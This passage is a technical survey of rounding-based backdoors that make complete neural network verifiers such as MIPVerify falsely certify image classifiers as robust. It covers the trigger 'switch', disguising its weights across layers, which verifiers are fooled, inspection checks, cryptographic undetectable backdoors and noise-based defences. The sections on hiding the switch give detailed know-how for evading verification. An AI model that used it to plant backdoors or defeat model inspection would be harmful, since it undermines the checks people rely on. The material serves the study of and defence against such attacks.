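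Within the radius, where each pixel ranges from 0 to 0.1, a random image is more likely to contain the trigger. Each of the nine pixels is on the required side of the threshold half the time, so the trigger occupies 1/512 of the admissible region. Zombori reports that this was too small for the random search methods to find. An inspector could still find it by running the network on 3,000 images drawn uniformly from the region, which takes little computation and would turn up the trigger at least once more than 99% of the time. But each additional pixel in the trigger halves its share of the region. A 5 × 5 checkerboard would occupy about one part in 33 million, and the builder would need only a few more weights to create it. Zombori also suggests connecting the switch to a neural network that recognises a particular symbol, which an attacker who did not know it would have to guess.

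A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a network from an untrusted builder is robust, and in practice it leaves nobody able to tell whether a verifier's "robust" verdict is true. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem with the benchmarks used to compare verifiers. When no verifier can prove a hard case and no attack can break it, the right answer is usually unknown, so the paper proposes a benchmark with hidden counterexamples. The backdoored MNIST network has the same advantage as a test case, since its builders know that every test image has a counterexample and where to find it. An inspector who receives such a network from someone else doesn't know this, and has to look for the fault in the verifier or in the weights.

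## Which verifiers are fooled, and at which step

MIPVerify certifies the backdoored digit classifier because its calculation fixes neuron C at 0 at some point. This can happen at several points, since MIPVerify computes bounds for the hidden neurons before it searches for a counterexample. Tests of other verifiers help narrow down the cause. Most that pass the problem to an optimisation solver miss the backdoor, while most that only propagate bounds through the network do not certify the classifier.

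### How MIPVerify can switch off a live neuron

MIPVerify tries to show that a ReLU's input never changes sign, because such a ReLU needs no binary variable. It starts with a fast, crude method and uses slower ones only for neurons that are still undecided.

The fast method is interval arithmetic, which adds up the extremes of a neuron's inputs as if they could all occur together. For the MNIST backdoor at radius 0.1, B ranges from 0 to 1, so C's input ranges from about −ω to 1. Szász and colleagues report that MIPVerify rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With ω = 2^54, the upper bound is 1 if the computer adds the bias of 1 last. If it first adds the 1 to 2^54, the sum rounds up to 2^54 + 4, and the upper bound is 4. If it first adds the 1 to −2^54, the upper bound is 2. The upper bound is therefore positive in any order of addition, so C remains undecided.

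MIPVerify's next method is a linear program that relaxes the undecided ReLUs in the earlier layers and finds the largest possible input to C. The correct answer is 1, but a solver that loses the 1 returns 0. According to the *Core Operations* page of MIPVerify's documentation, MIPVerify adopts the solver's value as the new bound whenever the solver reports an optimal solution. It compares this value with the interval bound only to check that the new bound is better, and stops with an error if it isn't. An upper bound of 0 is lower than an interval bound of 1, 2 or 4, so it passes this check. MIPVerify keeps the interval bound only if the solver runs out of time without finding a better one or fails to finish normally.

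In the procedure that Tjeng and colleagues describe, MIPVerify stops tightening a neuron's bounds as soon as the upper bound is at most 0, and replaces the ReLU with a constant 0. An upper bound of exactly 0 is therefore enough to remove C. C then has no binary variable, and no later step can reactivate it.

A verdict reached without branching would not look unusual in a log. For the clean host network at radius 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found that an average of 3,130 of the 4,804 ReLUs were provably always off and 1,553 always on, leaving 121 undecided. For more than 95% of the test images, the solver reached its verdict without branching on any binary variable. Most verdicts for this network therefore depend on the bounds, with little search afterwards that could expose a wrong bound.

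If the linear program keeps the 1, the verifier can still lose it at two other points. Zombori and colleagues describe a third bounding method, which starts solving the full MILP for a neuron's input but stops early. (Tjeng and colleagues went no further than the linear programs in their own experiments.) Stopping early is safe in exact arithmetic, because the best bound proven so far is valid even if it is loose. But the solver calculates that bound in floating point too.

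The last opportunity to find a counterexample is the final solve, where the solver can try setting C's binary variable to "on". The constraints then force C's output to equal its input. If the solver computes that input as 0 instead of 1, C outputs 0 even in the "on" case, so the shifted scores stay suppressed and the solver finds no counterexample there.

### What the experiments leave open

Zombori and colleagues' experiments show that MIPVerify gives a wrong verdict with three different solvers. The researchers don't report the intermediate bounds, so the experiments don't establish which step is responsible.

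The bias of 1 may disappear before the solver starts optimising. Solvers routinely simplify a problem by replacing fixed variables with their values, and the neuron that carries −ω to C always outputs 1. Because a linear constraint has only one constant term, this substitution would combine −ω and the bias into 1 − ω, which binary64 rounds to −ω. This could explain why three separate solvers made the same error, but it remains a conjecture.

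A researcher could settle the question by tracing the 1 through GLPK's open-source code or by changing MIPVerify's bounding method. With interval arithmetic alone, C would still be undecided at the final solve, so a false certificate would have to come from that solve or from how MIPVerify set it up.

### Tolerances as a second source of error

Solvers also accept small violations on purpose. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* explains that the solver has to allow for rounding when it checks a candidate solution. By default, according to the current edition, it treats a variable as an integer if its value is within 10^-5 of an integer, and a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by no more than 10^-6.

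These tolerances are harmless when the numbers in a problem are moderate, but C's input can be as low as −10^17. This lower bound is l in the ReLU constraint y ≤ z − l·(1 − a). If the solver accepts a = 0.99999 as 1, the constraint becomes y ≤ z + 10^12, and C may output 1 even though its input is far below zero. Such an error produces a false counterexample, which anyone can refute by running the network.

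A false certificate requires the opposite error, where the solver overlooks a solution. The test for optimality also has a tolerance of 10^-6. The solver stops, roughly, when no variable can improve the objective by more than that amount per unit of change. Suppose a variable can rise from 0 to 10^10 and each unit adds 10^-7 to an objective being maximised. The solver may leave the variable at 0 and report a maximum that is too low by 1,000. An upper bound that is too low can make the verifier treat a neuron that can activate as always inactive, or make the solver discard a subproblem that contains a counterexample.

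Gurobi advises users to keep coefficients within six orders of magnitude of each other, preferably between 10^-3 and 10^6, and to avoid large constants such as l here. C combines a weight of 10^17 with a bias of 1. When a model gives contradictory results, Gurobi first suggests tightening the constraint tolerance to 10^-9, but that wouldn't recover the 1, because binary64 loses it when adding it to a number as large as 10^17. Gurobi's *Guidelines for Numerical Issues* recommends reformulating the model instead, because changing parameters has limited benefit. But the builder chose the weights, and a verifier that changed them freely would be checking a different network.

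Gurobi doesn't claim the certainty that a complete verifier needs. Its *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* says that there is no simple way to check whether the result of a mixed-integer problem is optimal, and that the company cannot prove mathematically that it is. A "robust" verdict from MIPVerify is a claim of optimality, because it rules out any better solution.

### The 2021 trials

Zombori and colleagues also ran four other verifiers on their networks. They call the results preliminary because they used the public code without tuning and changed it only where necessary to process their networks.

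ReluVal, which uses interval arithmetic on symbolic expressions, found the counterexample in the simple network in every setting tested. It can't handle convolutional layers, so it was not tested on the MNIST backdoor. "Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier" still questions whether ReluVal is safe in general, because its code widens intervals by a fixed constant, whatever the size of the numbers, and does not account for rounding in the coefficients of its expressions. The paper suggests that someone could design an attack specifically for it.

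Neurify, ReluVal's successor, adds linear programs. In the simple network, it missed the counterexamples when the radius exceeded about 0.85 and found them at smaller radii. It declared all 1,000 images safe on the backdoored classifier, but this is weak evidence for the attack. If Neurify had only lost the 1, it would have been left with the host network, which isn't robust on every image. Going by MIPVerify's figures for the clean host, about 25 to 45 of the 1,000 images should still have failed. Zombori and colleagues saw infinite and undefined values among Neurify's bounds and suspect an implementation fault. On the clean host, Neurify stopped with errors on some images and never finished on others.

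The third verifier, nnenum, tracks sets of points described by linear constraints. It gave the correct answer for the simple network at a radius of 0.1. Zombori and colleagues then added a neuron so that C would be 1 only for inputs between 0.475 and 0.5. For an input of 0.55 and the same radius, nnenum wrongly answered "safe", although that whole range lay within the radius. On the backdoored classifier, with a limit of one minute per image, it called 180 of 980 correctly classified images safe and left the other 800 undecided.

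RefinePoly first computes bounds with the DeepPoly method, then uses a MILP solver if the bounds don't settle the case. On the clean host, it certified 928 of 980 images. On the backdoored version, it left 947 undecided and falsely certified the other 33.

### The 2025 retest

Szász and colleagues later ran the same attack on a larger set of verifiers, using the first 100 MNIST test images. They counted a verifier as sound on this test only if it certified none of the images. The complete verifiers certified the host network without the backdoor as robust on 97 of the 100.

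The table covers both sets of trials on the backdoored classifier and MIPVerify's result on the full test set. "Caught" means the verifier certified no images, and "missed" means it certified at least one. Szász and colleagues don't give the number of false certificates for this attack.

| Verifier | Method | 2021: false certificates | 2025: 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | intervals, linear programs, MILP | 9,562 of 10,000 | missed |
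| Neurify | symbolic intervals, linear programs | 1,000 of 1,000 | not tested |
| nnenum | sets with linear constraints | 180 of 980 | not tested |
| RefinePoly | DeepPoly, then MILP | 33 of 980 | missed |
| MN-BaB | optimised bounds, branch and bound | not tested | missed |
| β-CROWN, 64-bit | optimised bounds, branch and bound | not tested | caught |
| GCP-CROWN | as β-CROWN, with extra constraints | not tested | caught |
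| DeepPoly | bounds only | not tested | caught |
| DeepZ | bounds only | not tested | caught |
| RefineZono | DeepZ, then MILP | not tested | solver error |

DeepPoly and DeepZ are incomplete verifiers, so they catch the backdoor only in the sense that they returned "failed" for every image, without finding the trigger. This result gives an inspector neither a certificate nor proof of a fault. On the clean host, DeepPoly certifies 96 of the 100 images and DeepZ 94, so a network on which either certifies none would still stand out.

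Despite the attack, *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes MIPVerify as "sound and complete" and builds on its encoding. The paper's verifier, BaVerLy, uses MILPs to bound neurons in the early layers and to reach its verdicts. These are two of the steps where MIPVerify can lose the 1, so BaVerLy needs to be tested separately.

### Why cruder methods catch the backdoor

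Szász and colleagues say this pattern arises because the attack exploits numerical errors inside the verifier, so only verifiers "that use optimization in some form" are vulnerable. The best evidence comes from comparing DeepPoly with RefinePoly. DeepPoly certifies none of the 100 backdoored images. RefinePoly starts from DeepPoly's bounds and uses the solver only for images that these leave undecided, so its false certificates almost certainly come from the solver stage. That stage is meant to make the verifier complete, but it also makes it unsound for the real-arithmetic network.

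Outward rounding, which rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up, guarantees that the interval contains the exact result, whatever the order of addition. Solvers lack this guarantee. The exact result that the switch hides is 1, so a correct interval must include 1. DeepPoly and DeepZ widen their intervals further. For a number of 10^17, they add an error term of about 22 in each direction, which is far larger than the hidden 1.

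β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN ignore rounding errors in their own arithmetic, so this guarantee doesn't explain their success. Their loose bounds may have helped. If a relaxation overestimates B by just 10^-10, multiplying by 10^17 raises the upper bound on C's input by ten million, and the neuron remains undecided. They may also have added the bias after the weighted inputs. Szász and colleagues note that propagating bounds in this order, which is the usual one, does cover the hidden output. Their success doesn't prove that these two verifiers are sound, even for the real-arithmetic network.

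MN-BaB missed the backdoor that β-CROWN caught, although both verifiers tighten their bounds by adjusting parameters and split the problem into smaller ones. MN-BaB also adds a small constant in some places to allow for numerical error. The use of optimisation therefore doesn't fully distinguish the verifiers that fail from those that succeed, and the retest does not identify which operation in MN-BaB goes wrong.

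### Refuting verdicts on ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard found their false certificates in untampered networks. They trained one network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The first was provably robust on 94.63% of MNIST images at a radius of 0.1, and the second on 44.73% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2/255. From each dataset, they took 32 images that MIPVerify had certified.

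They darkened each image by multiplying all its pixels by the same factor, using binary search to find a factor at which MIPVerify still certified the image but a reduction of less than 10^-7 would change the verdict. To find the alteration with the smallest lead for the correct label, they used MIPVerify to check whether the lead could fall below a threshold, and narrowed the threshold to within 10^-7. They then added random noise to the altered image, as described earlier, for up to 1,000 rounds.

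Suitable starting images exist because the smallest lead within the radius changes continuously as the image changes. It is positive for an image on which the network is robust and negative for one that the network labels differently. Between the two, it therefore takes positive values arbitrarily close to zero, where a rounding error can decide the label.

Of the 82 successes in 320 attempts, 16 were on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. The Winograd convolution routine, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, was fooled in 32 of its 64 attempts. Jia and Rinard attribute the failures to solver timeouts and to differences between the verifier's arithmetic and the routine's, both of which could leave a lead too large to overcome.

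These numbers measure how often the search works. They give little indication of how often a certificate for a normal image is false, since all the false certificates were for darkened images. Szász and colleagues add that the search, unlike the switch, works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions. Here the networks ran in binary32 and Gurobi in binary64.

The slack in an incomplete verifier protects it against this search. CROWN, the bounding method from which β-CROWN developed, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, while MIPVerify certified every image in both sets. To make CROWN fail, Jia and Rinard had to build a network specifically for that. It passes a 13 × 13 image through a convolutional layer and two layers of 16 units, with random weights. The biases keep every ReLU in these layers active for all admissible inputs.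 The next neuron, u, has the largest bias at which it never becomes active, so its highest possible input is almost exactly zero. The network's two scores are u and the constant 10^-7.

CROWN proves that u is always 0, so the second class always wins and the network appears to be robust. But rounding errors can raise u above 10^-7 when the network runs. The results differ partly because verifiers typically merge layers whose ReLUs are always active into a single layer with combined weights, whereas PyTorch calculates the layers one after another, so the rounding differs. Jia and Rinard used up to 10,000 rounds of random changes and found counterexamples for all five convolution routines.

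Here u is off in real arithmetic and rounding in the deployed network turns it on, whereas in the switch, neuron C is on in real arithmetic and the verifier's rounding turns it off. The change in u is tiny, but the builder can enlarge it. Jia and Rinard suggest multiplying the scores by 10^7 and limiting them to between −2 and 2, so that they look like normal classification scores. The factor of 10^7 need not appear in the weights, because several consecutive layers can each multiply by 10.

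## Hiding the switch, and what weight inspection can find

The verifier receives the true weights, so an inspector who doubts its verdict can search them for the switch. The plain version is easy to find, so Zombori and colleagues also published a disguised version in which no weight is nearly as large as ω. They claim that a builder can make the switch harder to spot with some effort, but not that it is undetectable.

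### What gives the plain switch away

The clearest sign of the switch in the backdoored digit classifier is the size of two weights into neuron C, 10^17 and −10^17. The next largest weights that the builder adds are −2000, in the layer that suppresses one copy of the scores. Anyone who sorts the weights by magnitude will see the pair at once.

The constant neuron is another sign, because it is of little use in a trained network, where every neuron already has its own bias. In the digit classifier, it takes up a whole filter of zeros.

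The two large weights also cancel exactly. Ordinary training would hardly ever produce two weights that differ only in sign, let alone two this large that meet in the same neuron.

The rest of the backdoor leaves traces too. In the layer of 100 units alone, keeping the new neurons separate from the host's adds more than 11,000 zero weights. Some networks without backdoors also contain many zeros, because their builders removed unimportant connections to save computation. The 1000 added to all ten biases of the host's output layer and the weights of exactly 1 that copy the scores are harder to explain innocently.

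Szász and colleagues call their own backdoors "quite obvious to detect", because these also have very large weights and do not depend on the input. They suggest spreading the weights over several layers but did not test this. An inspector looking for large weights has to consider the number format. In binary32, ω is only 2^24 (about 17 million), so a limit chosen for binary64 could be far too high.

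### Spreading ω over many layers

The disguise replaces the single weight ω with a chain of n extra neurons between B and C. Each neuron multiplies the value it receives by one weight. The weights are positive and B is never negative, so the ReLUs change nothing, and the chain multiplies B by the product of its weights. A second chain does the same for the constant neuron. The final weights, which connect the chains to C, bring the two products to ω and −ω, so C still receives ωB − ω + 1.

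If all n weights were equal, each would be the nth root of ω. For ω = 2^54, this is about 6.5 (2^2.7) with 20 layers and about 2.1 (2^1.08) with 50. Zombori and colleagues draw each weight from a normal distribution with this mean and a standard deviation a quarter as large, and redraw any negative value. With 20 layers, about 95% of the weights lie between 3.3 and 9.7. None is likely to be as large in magnitude as the weight of −20 that connects the trigger pixel to neuron A in the digit classifier.

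They also hide the constant neuron's fixed zero input by replacing it with the output of a neuron such as ReLU(x − 2), which is 0 for every x between 0 and 1. Both neurons appear to be connected to the input x, and an inspector has to consider the range of x to notice that they never change.

The last weight in each chain must compensate for the random variation in the others, so it can stand out. For n = 50, the stated distribution implies that the product of the drawn weights typically falls short of ω by a factor of about six. In roughly one chain out of six, the last weight would have to be more than 40, while the others are around 2.

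The two products must also have the same absolute value, and rounding sometimes makes them differ slightly. In at least 70% of cases, the first random draw gave a matching pair. If the first draw fails, the builder can draw again, and at that rate the chance of five failures in a row is below 0.3%. Products that match in floating point may still differ in exact arithmetic.

### How often the disguise worked

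Zombori and colleagues tested the disguise on the small two-class network, with the same 500 values of σ and 17 values of ω as before. They drew new weights for each combination and tried both 20 and 50 layers, for a total of 17,000 networks. For every ω above 2^54, MIPVerify missed the hidden class with all three solvers.

At ω = 2^54, the disguise still fooled all three solvers in 92.3% to 98.7% of cases, depending on the number of layers and the range of σ, though neither seems to matter much. The lowest rate, for 20 layers and σ between −4 and −3, reflects only about three failures in about 40 networks. Averaged over all values of σ, the rate is about 97% for both 20 and 50 layers.

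In the remaining cases, at least one solver found a counterexample. Zombori and colleagues do not explain why, but multiplying 20 or 50 rounded weights could easily give a product slightly below 2^54, where the 1 is no longer guaranteed to be lost. These failures should give an inspector little reassurance, because the builder can choose a larger ω.

These results do not cover a disguised switch inside an image classifier. The published diagram of the backdoored digit classifier still shows the two weights of 10^17 and −10^17. That classifier has only four layers, so a chain of 20 or 50 more would itself be conspicuous.

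### Inspections that still apply

Zombori and colleagues ran the disguised networks through MIPVerify, with and without random noise on the weights, but they report no test of a detector on either version of the switch. Szász and colleagues report none on their backdoors either. We can only infer from the construction what other checks would find, and neither paper measures how often such checks would wrongly flag networks without a backdoor.

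Multiplying the weights along each path exposes a large weight that has been split across layers. A program can do this without listing every path. It works through the network layer by layer and records, for each neuron, the largest absolute product of any path leading to it. This takes about as much work as running the network once. At C, the result is at least about ω, however many layers share the weight. But very deep networks can have large path products without a backdoor. For example, a path through 50 layers with a weight of 2 in each would also reach 2^50.

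Running the network is an even simpler way to find the switch. The second chain starts from the constant neuron, so its values are large whether or not the input contains the trigger. With 20 layers and ω = 2^54, the tenth neuron outputs about 10^8 and the last about 10^16. A disguised switch in the digit classifier would also output values this large on an ordinary test image, while the host's scores stay below 1000. The disguise makes the switch easier to find in this respect, because in the plain version the large numbers occur only inside C's sum, and the switch's neurons output at most 1 on an ordinary image.

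Interval arithmetic can find the constant neurons. If a neuron's lower and upper bounds are equal over the whole input range, its output never changes. Neurons that always output 0 are not suspicious on their own, since many of the clean host's ReLUs are also off throughout the region around a typical test image. A neuron that always outputs 10^8 is much harder to explain. MIPVerify already computes interval bounds in its first step, so an inspector could start from those.

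The disguise also leaves the sum in C unchanged. The sum's large terms are about 2^54, so rounding can change a partial sum by as much as 2, but C's highest correct value is 1. Rounding can therefore determine whether C is ever active. The host's scores stay below 1000, where a single rounding error is less than 10^-13. An inspector could flag every neuron whose possible rounding error is at least as large as its highest value.

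Ordinary test images do not reveal this cancellation because, without the trigger, B is 0 and C adds only −ω and 1. The check therefore needs bounds over all admissible inputs, including those that contain the trigger. DeepPoly and DeepZ already compute such bounds and allow for rounding.

The table shows what each check should find, going by the construction alone.

| Check | Plain switch | Disguised switch |
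|---|---|---|
| Largest single weight | found | missed |
| Neurons with only zero weights | found | missed |
| Largest product of weights along a path | found | found |
| Neurons that are constant over the input range | found | found |
| Largest neuron output on an ordinary image | missed | found |
| Possible rounding error compared with a neuron's highest value | found | found |

Zombori and colleagues mention further ways to hide the switch, such as adding negative weights that lead to neurons with no effect, or imitating the host's weight distribution, but they tested neither. Both would make a histogram of the weights look less unusual. But as long as C still adds two terms of size ω, its sum would reveal the switch.

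All these checks depend on knowing what to look for. A check designed for values near 10^16 would miss Murray's network, which has biases of only one million, and the network that Jia and Rinard built to fool CROWN, in which no value comes close to ω.

### What a proof of undetectability says

Zombori and colleagues expect that disguises and detectors could lead to an arms race. Cryptographers have studied whether a builder can win such a race outright. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a client, such as a bank, that pays an untrusted company to train a classifier.

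In their definition, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. One trains a classifier and also produces a secret key. The other uses the key to alter an input slightly so that the classifier changes its label. The backdoor is undetectable, relative to an honest training algorithm, if no efficient program can tell the backdoored networks from the honest ones. Let h be a network from the honest algorithm and h̃ one from the backdoored algorithm. For every randomised program D that runs in polynomial time and answers 0 or 1, the difference

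|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h̃) = 1]|

must be negligible. This means that, as the security parameter n grows, the difference shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c. The definition compares two distributions of networks, so whether a backdoor is undetectable depends on what honest networks look like.

It also depends on what D can see. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes two settings, a distinction due to Goldwasser and her co-authors. In the black-box setting, D can only choose inputs and observe the outputs. In the white-box setting, D also sees every weight and the training data. An inspector who reads the weights is in the white-box setting.

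The black-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues works for any classifier and has a similar layout to the rounding backdoor. A subnetwork beside the host checks for a trigger, and a selector overrides the host's answer when it finds one. The trigger is a digital signature hidden in the input, which only the holder of the secret key can produce. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), no efficient program without the key can find a triggering input, even if it can read all the weights. But someone who reads the weights may be able to see that there is a backdoor.

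Goldwasser and colleagues prove white-box undetectability for two much narrower families of networks. Both have a single hidden layer whose weights are random and stay as they are during training. In the first family, random Fourier feature networks, hidden unit i computes

cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where gᵢ is a vector of normally distributed random numbers, bᵢ is a random phase, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of their coordinates with those of x. Training sets only the weights that combine these units into a score, and the sign of the score gives the label.

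To plant the backdoor, the trainer chooses a secret vector s and draws every gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is very close to half an odd number, such as 3.5. Adding s to an input then shifts each cosine by half a period. Every hidden unit changes sign, so the score changes sign and the label flips. Telling these vectors from vectors drawn at random without a backdoor is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. The proof assumes that at least one of two such problems is hard even for quantum computers.

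The second family consists of ReLU networks that compare the average output of their hidden units with a threshold. The trainer draws the random weights with slightly more variance in one secret direction, which involves only a few input coordinates. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input raises the average above the threshold, so this backdoor can change the label only for inputs that start below it. The backdoor is undetectable if the planted clique conjecture holds, which says that no efficient algorithm can tell a random graph from one with a hidden group of nodes that are all connected to each other, provided the group is small enough.

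### Later results

The 2022 proof does not easily extend to ordinary trained networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons. The weights of a trained network do not follow a known random distribution, so there is no clear standard for what a network without a backdoor looks like. Trained networks also usually have several layers, and a signal planted in one layer has to persist through the others.

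*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) proves white-box undetectability for any training method, as long as obfuscation follows training. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. The result also requires honest developers to obfuscate their networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) objects to this requirement and adds that the constructions are far too inefficient for practical use.

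*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves, by contrast, that a defender can recover the trigger condition when an attacker installs a backdoor only through the labels of the training data. Any training procedure that installs the condition this way is also a procedure for learning it, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure. The result does not help against a rounding switch, because the proof excludes backdoors that the builder writes directly into the weights. It also concerns recovering a trigger from labelled examples, which is a different task from noticing that a network has a backdoor.

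### Why the proof does not protect a rounding switch

A backdoor is undetectable only if every efficient test fails to find it. An inspector can detect the plain switch by looking for a weight above 10^15. For the disguised switch, an inspector could look for neuron outputs near 10^16, assuming that honest training almost never produces them. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues escape such tests because they are hidden in random weights that an honest network would also contain, whereas the switch consists of weights that would be unexpected in an honestly trained network.

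The switch with a single-pixel trigger is detectable even with only black-box access, because half of all admissible images activate it. Larger triggers are harder to find by running the network, but nobody has proved that every efficient search for them must fail. An inspector who finds C can also work out the trigger from the weights, by following C's connections back to A to see which pixels matter and how bright they have to be. If the backdoor checks a digital signature instead, reading the weights does not tell the inspector how to produce a trigger.

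The two kinds of backdoor also evade different kinds of examination. The cryptographic proofs cover only programs that run in polynomial time, whereas a complete verifier may need exponential time. The two white-box constructions don't depend on rounding, so their counterexamples exist in real arithmetic. A complete verifier would find them if it were sound for the real-arithmetic network, could handle the network's activations and had enough time. Complete verifiers miss the rounding switch, but an inspector who knows the construction can find it quickly.

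A fast certifier that approved honest networks and rejected backdoored ones would be the kind of efficient test that the proof rules out. A sound fast certifier can therefore almost never approve an honest network from these families at a radius large enough to include the backdoor's changes. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle to certifying robustness. For the same reason, no efficient inspection of the weights can rule out every backdoor, though an inspector may be able to rule out the published switches.

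A client could instead demand a proof that the weights came from an agreed training procedure. This would exclude the published switches, since an honest training run would not produce their weights. To exclude the white-box backdoors, the client would also have to control or check the random numbers, because the dishonest trainer follows the procedure exactly in every other respect. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The approach also suits only clients who need computing power, since a client who hires a company for its expertise may have no agreed procedure to check against.

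## Perturbing the weights before verification

The switch works only if the two large terms in neuron C cancel down to the last bit. An inspector can upset that balance without knowing where the switch is, or whether there is one, by adding a little random noise to every weight before running the verifier. Zombori and colleagues propose this as a defence against their own attack. They replace each weight or bias w with a random value ŵ, drawn uniformly from the range

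w − ε|w| ≤ ŵ ≤ w + ε|w|,

where ε is a small number such as 10^-9. Because the noise is proportional to the weight, zero weights stay zero and no weight changes sign.

They first considered giving the verifier higher precision than the network. This might stop the switch, they write, but it would allow a similar attack, in which the builder causes the running network to make a rounding error that the more precise verifier misses. They therefore assume binary64 for both the verifier and the network, and change the weights instead.

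The defence relies on a difference between trained and hand-built weights. Training proceeds in random steps and often includes techniques such as weight decay and dropout, which make a network less dependent on the exact value of any one weight. A trained network therefore usually behaves the same after a tiny change to its weights, which is also why many networks run well at low precision. The same kind of change to the hand-built weights in C does alter how its sum behaves.

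### What is left when the large terms no longer cancel

In the small two-class network, A is 0 for every x up to about 0.5, so C's input is the same for all of them. Five noisy parameters affect it: B's bias, the weight ω, the weight −ω, the bias of the constant neuron, and C's own bias. If u₀ to u₄ are independent random numbers between −ε and ε, C's input is

ω(1 + u₁)(1 + u₀) − ω(1 + u₂)(1 + u₃) + (1 + u₄).

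Multiplying out, and dropping the terms that contain a product of two u's or u₄ alone, leaves approximately

ω(u₀ + u₁ − u₂ − u₃) + 1.

Without noise, the bracket is 0, so the 1 alone determines whether C is active. With noise, the first term is of order ωε, which is about 1.8 × 10^7 for ω = 2^54 and ε = 10^-9, and it can be at most four times that. Rounding may still remove the 1, but a change of 1 does not affect the sign of a sum of several million.

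The sum is as likely to lie above 1 as below it, because swapping the two pairs of random numbers reverses the sign of the bracket. Rounding could decide the outcome if the sum fell between 0 and 1, but with these values of ω and ε the chance of that is about one in 54 million. C's input is therefore negative in almost exactly half of all draws and positive in the other half.

The builder can't avoid the effect of this noise by choosing other values. Binary64 arithmetic loses C's bias to rounding only if the large terms are about 2^53 times as large as the bias. Noise of relative size 10^-9 on those terms is still about nine million times the bias, and a larger ω increases this ratio. Spreading ω over n layers doesn't help, because the combined noise then grows by a factor of about √n.

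### The switch is either off or visible

If the sum is negative, C outputs 0 for every x up to 0.5, and also for every larger x, because B only falls as x rises. The network therefore no longer has the hidden class. In the digit classifier, the backdoor stays off whatever the value of the top-left pixel, and only the host's scores reach the output.

If the sum is positive, C outputs several million where it used to output 1. The other score, y₂ = ReLU(1 − 2C), is still 0, so the hidden class still wins for x up to 0.5, and the boundary moves by only a few times ε. In the digit classifier, where ω is 10^17, C outputs roughly 10^8 when the trigger is present. The network then subtracts 2000 times that amount, instead of 2000, from the plain copy of the scores. The ReLU outputs 0 in both cases, so the backdoor works as before.

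After the perturbation, the linear program that bounds C's input should return a maximum in the millions, where it could previously return 0, so MIPVerify should no longer fix C at 0. The table traces the input x = 0.25 through the network for ω = 2^54 when the bracket equals −5 × 10^-10 or +5 × 10^-10.

| | No noise | Negative draw | Positive draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to C, 1 kept | 1 | about −9 million | about 9 million |
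| Input to C, 1 lost | 0 | about −9 million | about 9 million |
| Class in the deployed network | hidden | visible | hidden |
| Class in the verifier's arithmetic | visible | visible | hidden |

The two classes differ only in the column without noise. After a negative draw, a "robust" verdict is correct for the perturbed network but gives the inspector no information about the original network, which still has its backdoor.

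An inspector can get around this by repeating the verification with fresh noise. The chance that at least one of n independent draws leaves the switch active is 1 − (1/2)^n. Six draws give 98.4% and seven give 99.2%, so reaching 99% takes seven.

### Measurements

Zombori and colleagues measured how much noise the digit classifier tolerates, with and without the backdoor. The accuracy figures in the table are averages over ten perturbed networks. They computed the adversarial errors using MIPVerify with Gurobi at the usual radius of 0.1. For the last column, they chose one perturbed network per noise level from those in which the backdoor still worked.

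| ε | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, backdoored | Adversarial error, clean | Adversarial error, working backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-1 | 97.88% | 11.18% | not tested | not tested |
| 10^-2 | 98.11% | 37.44% | not tested | not tested |
| 10^-3 | 98.10% | 97.25% | 4.37% | 75.85% |
| 10^-4 | 98.11% | 98.105% | not tested | not tested |
| 10^-5 | 98.11% | 98.105% | not tested | not tested |
| 10^-6 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 4.38% | 91.03% |
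| 10^-9 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 4.38% | 98.3% |
| 0 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% |

Small noise does no measurable harm to the clean network. At noise levels of 10^-6 and 10^-9, MIPVerify returned the same verdict as without noise for every test image, so the totals do not match merely because changes cancelled out.

The defence worked on the small two-class network, where MIPVerify found the hidden class in every perturbed network that still contained it, at all three noise levels. The researchers reused their earlier values of σ and ω and tested both the plain switch and the disguised one. They ran these tests only with Gurobi, so the results may not hold for CPLEX and GLPK.

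The results for the digit classifier are less clear-cut. Every test image has a counterexample when the backdoor works, so the last column should be 100% in the first three rows that have a result. MIPVerify missed the counterexample for 24.15%, 8.97% and 1.7% of the images. An inspector who checks the whole test set would be unlikely to overlook the backdoor, because the adversarial error rises from 4.38% to more than 75%. But a certificate for a single image could still be false, even after a draw that leaves the switch exposed.

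This also affects the number of draws needed. Suppose each draw independently exposes the backdoor on a given image with probability equal to half the measured share. At ε = 10^-9, seven draws still give about a 99% chance of exposing it, but at ε = 10^-3 it takes ten.

Oddly, the verifier misses more when more noise is added. Zombori writes in his thesis that he cannot explain this, but guesses that large numbers in the constraints for C may cause trouble in the solver. With ω = 10^17, the two large weights differ by between 10^8 and 10^14, depending on ε, and numbers of that size enter those constraints. His guess fits Gurobi's warnings about large coefficients. However, each figure comes from a single perturbed network, and nobody has repeated the measurement with other draws to see how much it varies.

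### Why the backdoored network tolerates less noise

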